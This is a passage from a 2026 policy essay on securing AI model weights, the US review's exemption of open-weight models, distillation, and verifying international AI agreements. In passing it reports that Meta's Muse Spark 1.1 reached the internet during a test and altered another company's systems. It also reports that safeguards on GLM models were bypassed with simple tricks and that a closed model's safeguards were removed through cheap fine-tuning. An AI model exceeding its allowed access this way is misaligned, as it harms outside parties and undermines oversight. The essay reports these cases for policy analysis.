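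There are two reasons to think the real gap is larger. First, open models do worse on unfamiliar tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Second, all these comparisons use closed models that customers can already buy, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months, and open models take three more months to match it after release, a thief who took it on the first day would be seven months ahead of the public. Security therefore delays access the longest for the models most worth stealing.

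### Why does the US review leave out open-weight models?

The review framework that the White House completed in August apparently does not cover open-weight models, though outsiders can't check because the text is secret. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption also covers Chinese ones.

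MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy thinks it went too far, because a model the government should not ban may still need testing.

Critics of the exemption have fairly strong evidence that open models can be dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently have exempted that version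 from the review.

People who defend the exemption argue that a safety review would achieve little, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model within minutes. They add that a ban would not stop anyone abroad from downloading the model. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a few platforms, such as Hugging Face, and run them on computers rented from companies that a US ban could reach. A ban would make dangerous models harder to find even if it could not eliminate them.

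That reply holds for careless users and many criminals, but not for a foreign state or a skilled group with its own computers. Timing also matters, because a ban imposed after a developer has published the weights can only limit their spread, whereas a review before publication can keep them private. The exemption removes that review for models whose release is irreversible.

A developer that intends to publish a model has little reason to guard the weights before release. If it then discovers a dangerous ability and decides not to publish, the weights are worth stealing and may be poorly protected. A sensible rule would require such a developer to secure the weights until it has finished testing the model.

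### Would restricting open models make people less safe?

Restricting open models would reduce their benefits. AISI notes that an organisation can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. For many countries, open models are also the only realistic way to have an advanced model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics processors that advanced models need.

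Gomes argues that restrictions without a good alternative could move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. People who lost legal access would turn to informal copies or to foreign providers with less oversight. Closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed safeguards from one of OpenAI's by retraining it through the company's own service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. Gomes prefers controls built into chips, which could record or limit what people run, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

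Some of this evidence is about other restrictions, such as chip controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade those controls but is little evidence of what they would do if a few models stayed unpublished. The retraining example also omits that OpenAI can screen retraining requests and close an account, while Z.AI can do neither once someone has downloaded its weights. The proposed chip controls would not cover chips that people already own.

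The argument is most convincing against a ban on all open models. A government could instead hold back only models that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and poorer countries would still have access to nearly everything else. They would lose some of the newest models for a while, possibly including the best ones for cyber defence.

Anthropic takes a similar position. In its July statement, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. It wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. It has a commercial interest in these measures, because open models and distillation both take business from companies that sell closed models. But its main worry in the statement is authoritarian governments,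 and publication is irrelevant to that worry. The company argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

### Independent development and leaked methods

Security at one company cannot prevent another from building a similar model. The supply of chips is the strongest barrier to that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

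That difference alone would suggest a long American lead. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, a country with 7.2 times less computing power would need almost 23 months to catch up. But the measured gaps are three to seven months. The calculation is crude, since American companies divide their chips among many models and use a large share to serve customers. Even so, Chinese developers have clearly found ways to make up for having fewer chips. Distillation is probably one of them, and better research methods are another.

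Research methods can also leak, and they are much harder to guard than a single large file. By the same estimate, a method that cuts the necessary computing power by a quarter is worth a little over three months of progress. A rival that learned it could gain about as much time as the entire current gap on general tests, without obtaining the weights.

In practice, a rival would often gain less from a stolen method, because it may have found the method already or may lack the chips to make full use of it. Still, a country that cares about its lead should spend part of its security budget on measures that protect ideas as well as weights, such as vetting staff and isolating research networks.

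### What the months are worth

If a rival state is three months behind and could draw level by stealing a model, perfect weight security delays it by at most three months. Reducing the chance of theft from 60% to 10% delays it by a month and a half on average. The benefit recurs with each new model, however, because a rival that could otherwise draw level each time by theft stays behind until it closes the gap by other means.

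The best example of a useful head start is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open model with similar hacking abilities, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, so they have some interest in making a competitor look dangerous, but CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open model for hacking. In the Anthropic tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

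If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and put it online, defenders would have lost most of those five months. The five months helped defenders even if they fixed only some flaws. If they can repair half of the remaining serious flaws every two months, 35% would remain after three months and 12.5% after six.

Defenders who find a flaw also need to get the fix to users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A head start is therefore more useful to a company that can update its users' software quickly.

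For biological weapons, a delay of a few months would accomplish much less. Anthropic expects that defending against a new pandemic virus would take several years even in the best case. If it took three years, a three-month delay would provide a twelfth of the time needed. Governments could use the delay to stockpile masks or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they would still be mostly unprepared when a similar model became public.

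A lead can also allow time for caution, provided nobody steals the model in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week delay in training, for instance, uses up about half of a three-month lead. But even the full three months is far shorter than the many years of slower development that Lifland thought necessary.

Security is worth more if other developers are careful about what they publish. Suppose criminals could steal a dangerous model after one month, and an open equivalent would appear after six. Securing the weights for two years would then delay the criminals by only five months. If testing also kept all equivalents unpublished for those two years, the delay would be 23 months. Testing without security would not delay them at all, because they could still steal the original after one month. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from criminals for longer than an open equivalent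 now takes to appear therefore needs both measures, and foreign governments have to take part in them.

### Secure weights as the basis of a treaty

Governments might agree to slow the development of AI models or to limit what they do, for example by banning their use in attacks on power grids. Each government would want to check that the others were complying, and secure weights would make that easier, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). One promising method is to prevent weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor it closely.

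Inspectors can watch only the copies they know about. If they detect 90% of violations at the declared sites, and every copy is at one of those sites, they will probably catch a government that cheats. But if the government can move a copy to a secret site, it will cheat there, and the detection rate at the declared sites won't matter.

Good security for weights also lets a government admit foreign inspectors safely. Without it, the government may refuse them because they could leave with its best model. Some of the same equipment could both protect weights and restrict training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but can send very little outside. Such a group could still answer questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not easily join a large training run spread over many sites, which requires constant data transfers.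 The limit on outgoing data would also make it slow to copy the weights out.

Checking that nobody is training a forbidden model requires further measures. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. The operator would record what the chips did, and inspectors would repeat some of the work to check the record. Another option is to put a secure processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart think one version of this processor could take less than two years to design and test, and that governments could add it to existing chips.

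Two governments host roughly 82% of the world's AI computing power, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so an agreement between them would cover most of the world's AI chips. The remaining 18% is enough to train a dangerous model, especially as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and training spread over many small sites among the main difficulties in verifying such an agreement, and most of the verification methods they propose need years of research first.

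Inspections can't rule out that a government copied a model before the inspectors arrived, and the government has no way to prove that it didn't. Confinement is therefore best suited to models whose training begins at a monitored site after the agreement takes effect. It also fails if a developer outside the agreement publishes an equivalent model.

Scher and Thiergart observe that a treaty might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if strict chip controls and very secure weights preserved the American lead, because the US government could then regulate frontier development on its own. That was a reasonable possibility in 2024, but it now looks unlikely because Chinese developers are publishing models only a few months behind the best American ones.

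### Could stronger security make the rivalry worse?

A government that can steal a rival's models has some protection against falling behind. If better security prevents the theft, that government may spend more on its own programme or try to sabotage a model it cannot copy. It will also know less about what its rival has, and military planners tend to assume the worst about weapons they can't see. Beijing would see tighter security as one more part of a policy that already includes chip controls and a campaign against distillation.

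A country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk of losing it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader was only as careful as its lead allowed, and teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. The model leaves out sabotage and war, so it can't settle how secrecy affects real races, but it shows that secrecy doesn't always make a race more dangerous.

Governments can reduce the danger by protecting the weights while telling each other which dangerous abilities their models have. Each could also let the other verify its test results. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests on chips that accept only code both sides have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a state, which is another reason to fund the research on confidential computing.

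In September 2026, the United States and China showed signs of both rivalry and cooperation on AI. After the American advisory, Mao Ning denied the charges but also said that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. ABC News expected the subject to come up when President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, and MacCarthy wrote that separate talks on AI safety would begin in September. Martindale reported that by September 18, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

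An accusation, a threat and a plan to talk do not limit any model or open any data centre to inspectors. Lifland still wrote in December that the world would probably need an international agreement. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical risks, as their police forces already do against online scams and child abuse images. Anthropic sees biological weapons as the most plausible subject, since a pandemic would threaten China too. An agreement to test new models for that danger alone before publishing them would require much less trust than a treaty on all frontier AI. But the United States would find it awkward to ask China to test its open models while exempting American ones. MacCarthy argues that by exempting them, the United States gives up the chance to offer access to the American market as an incentive, open only to models that pass.
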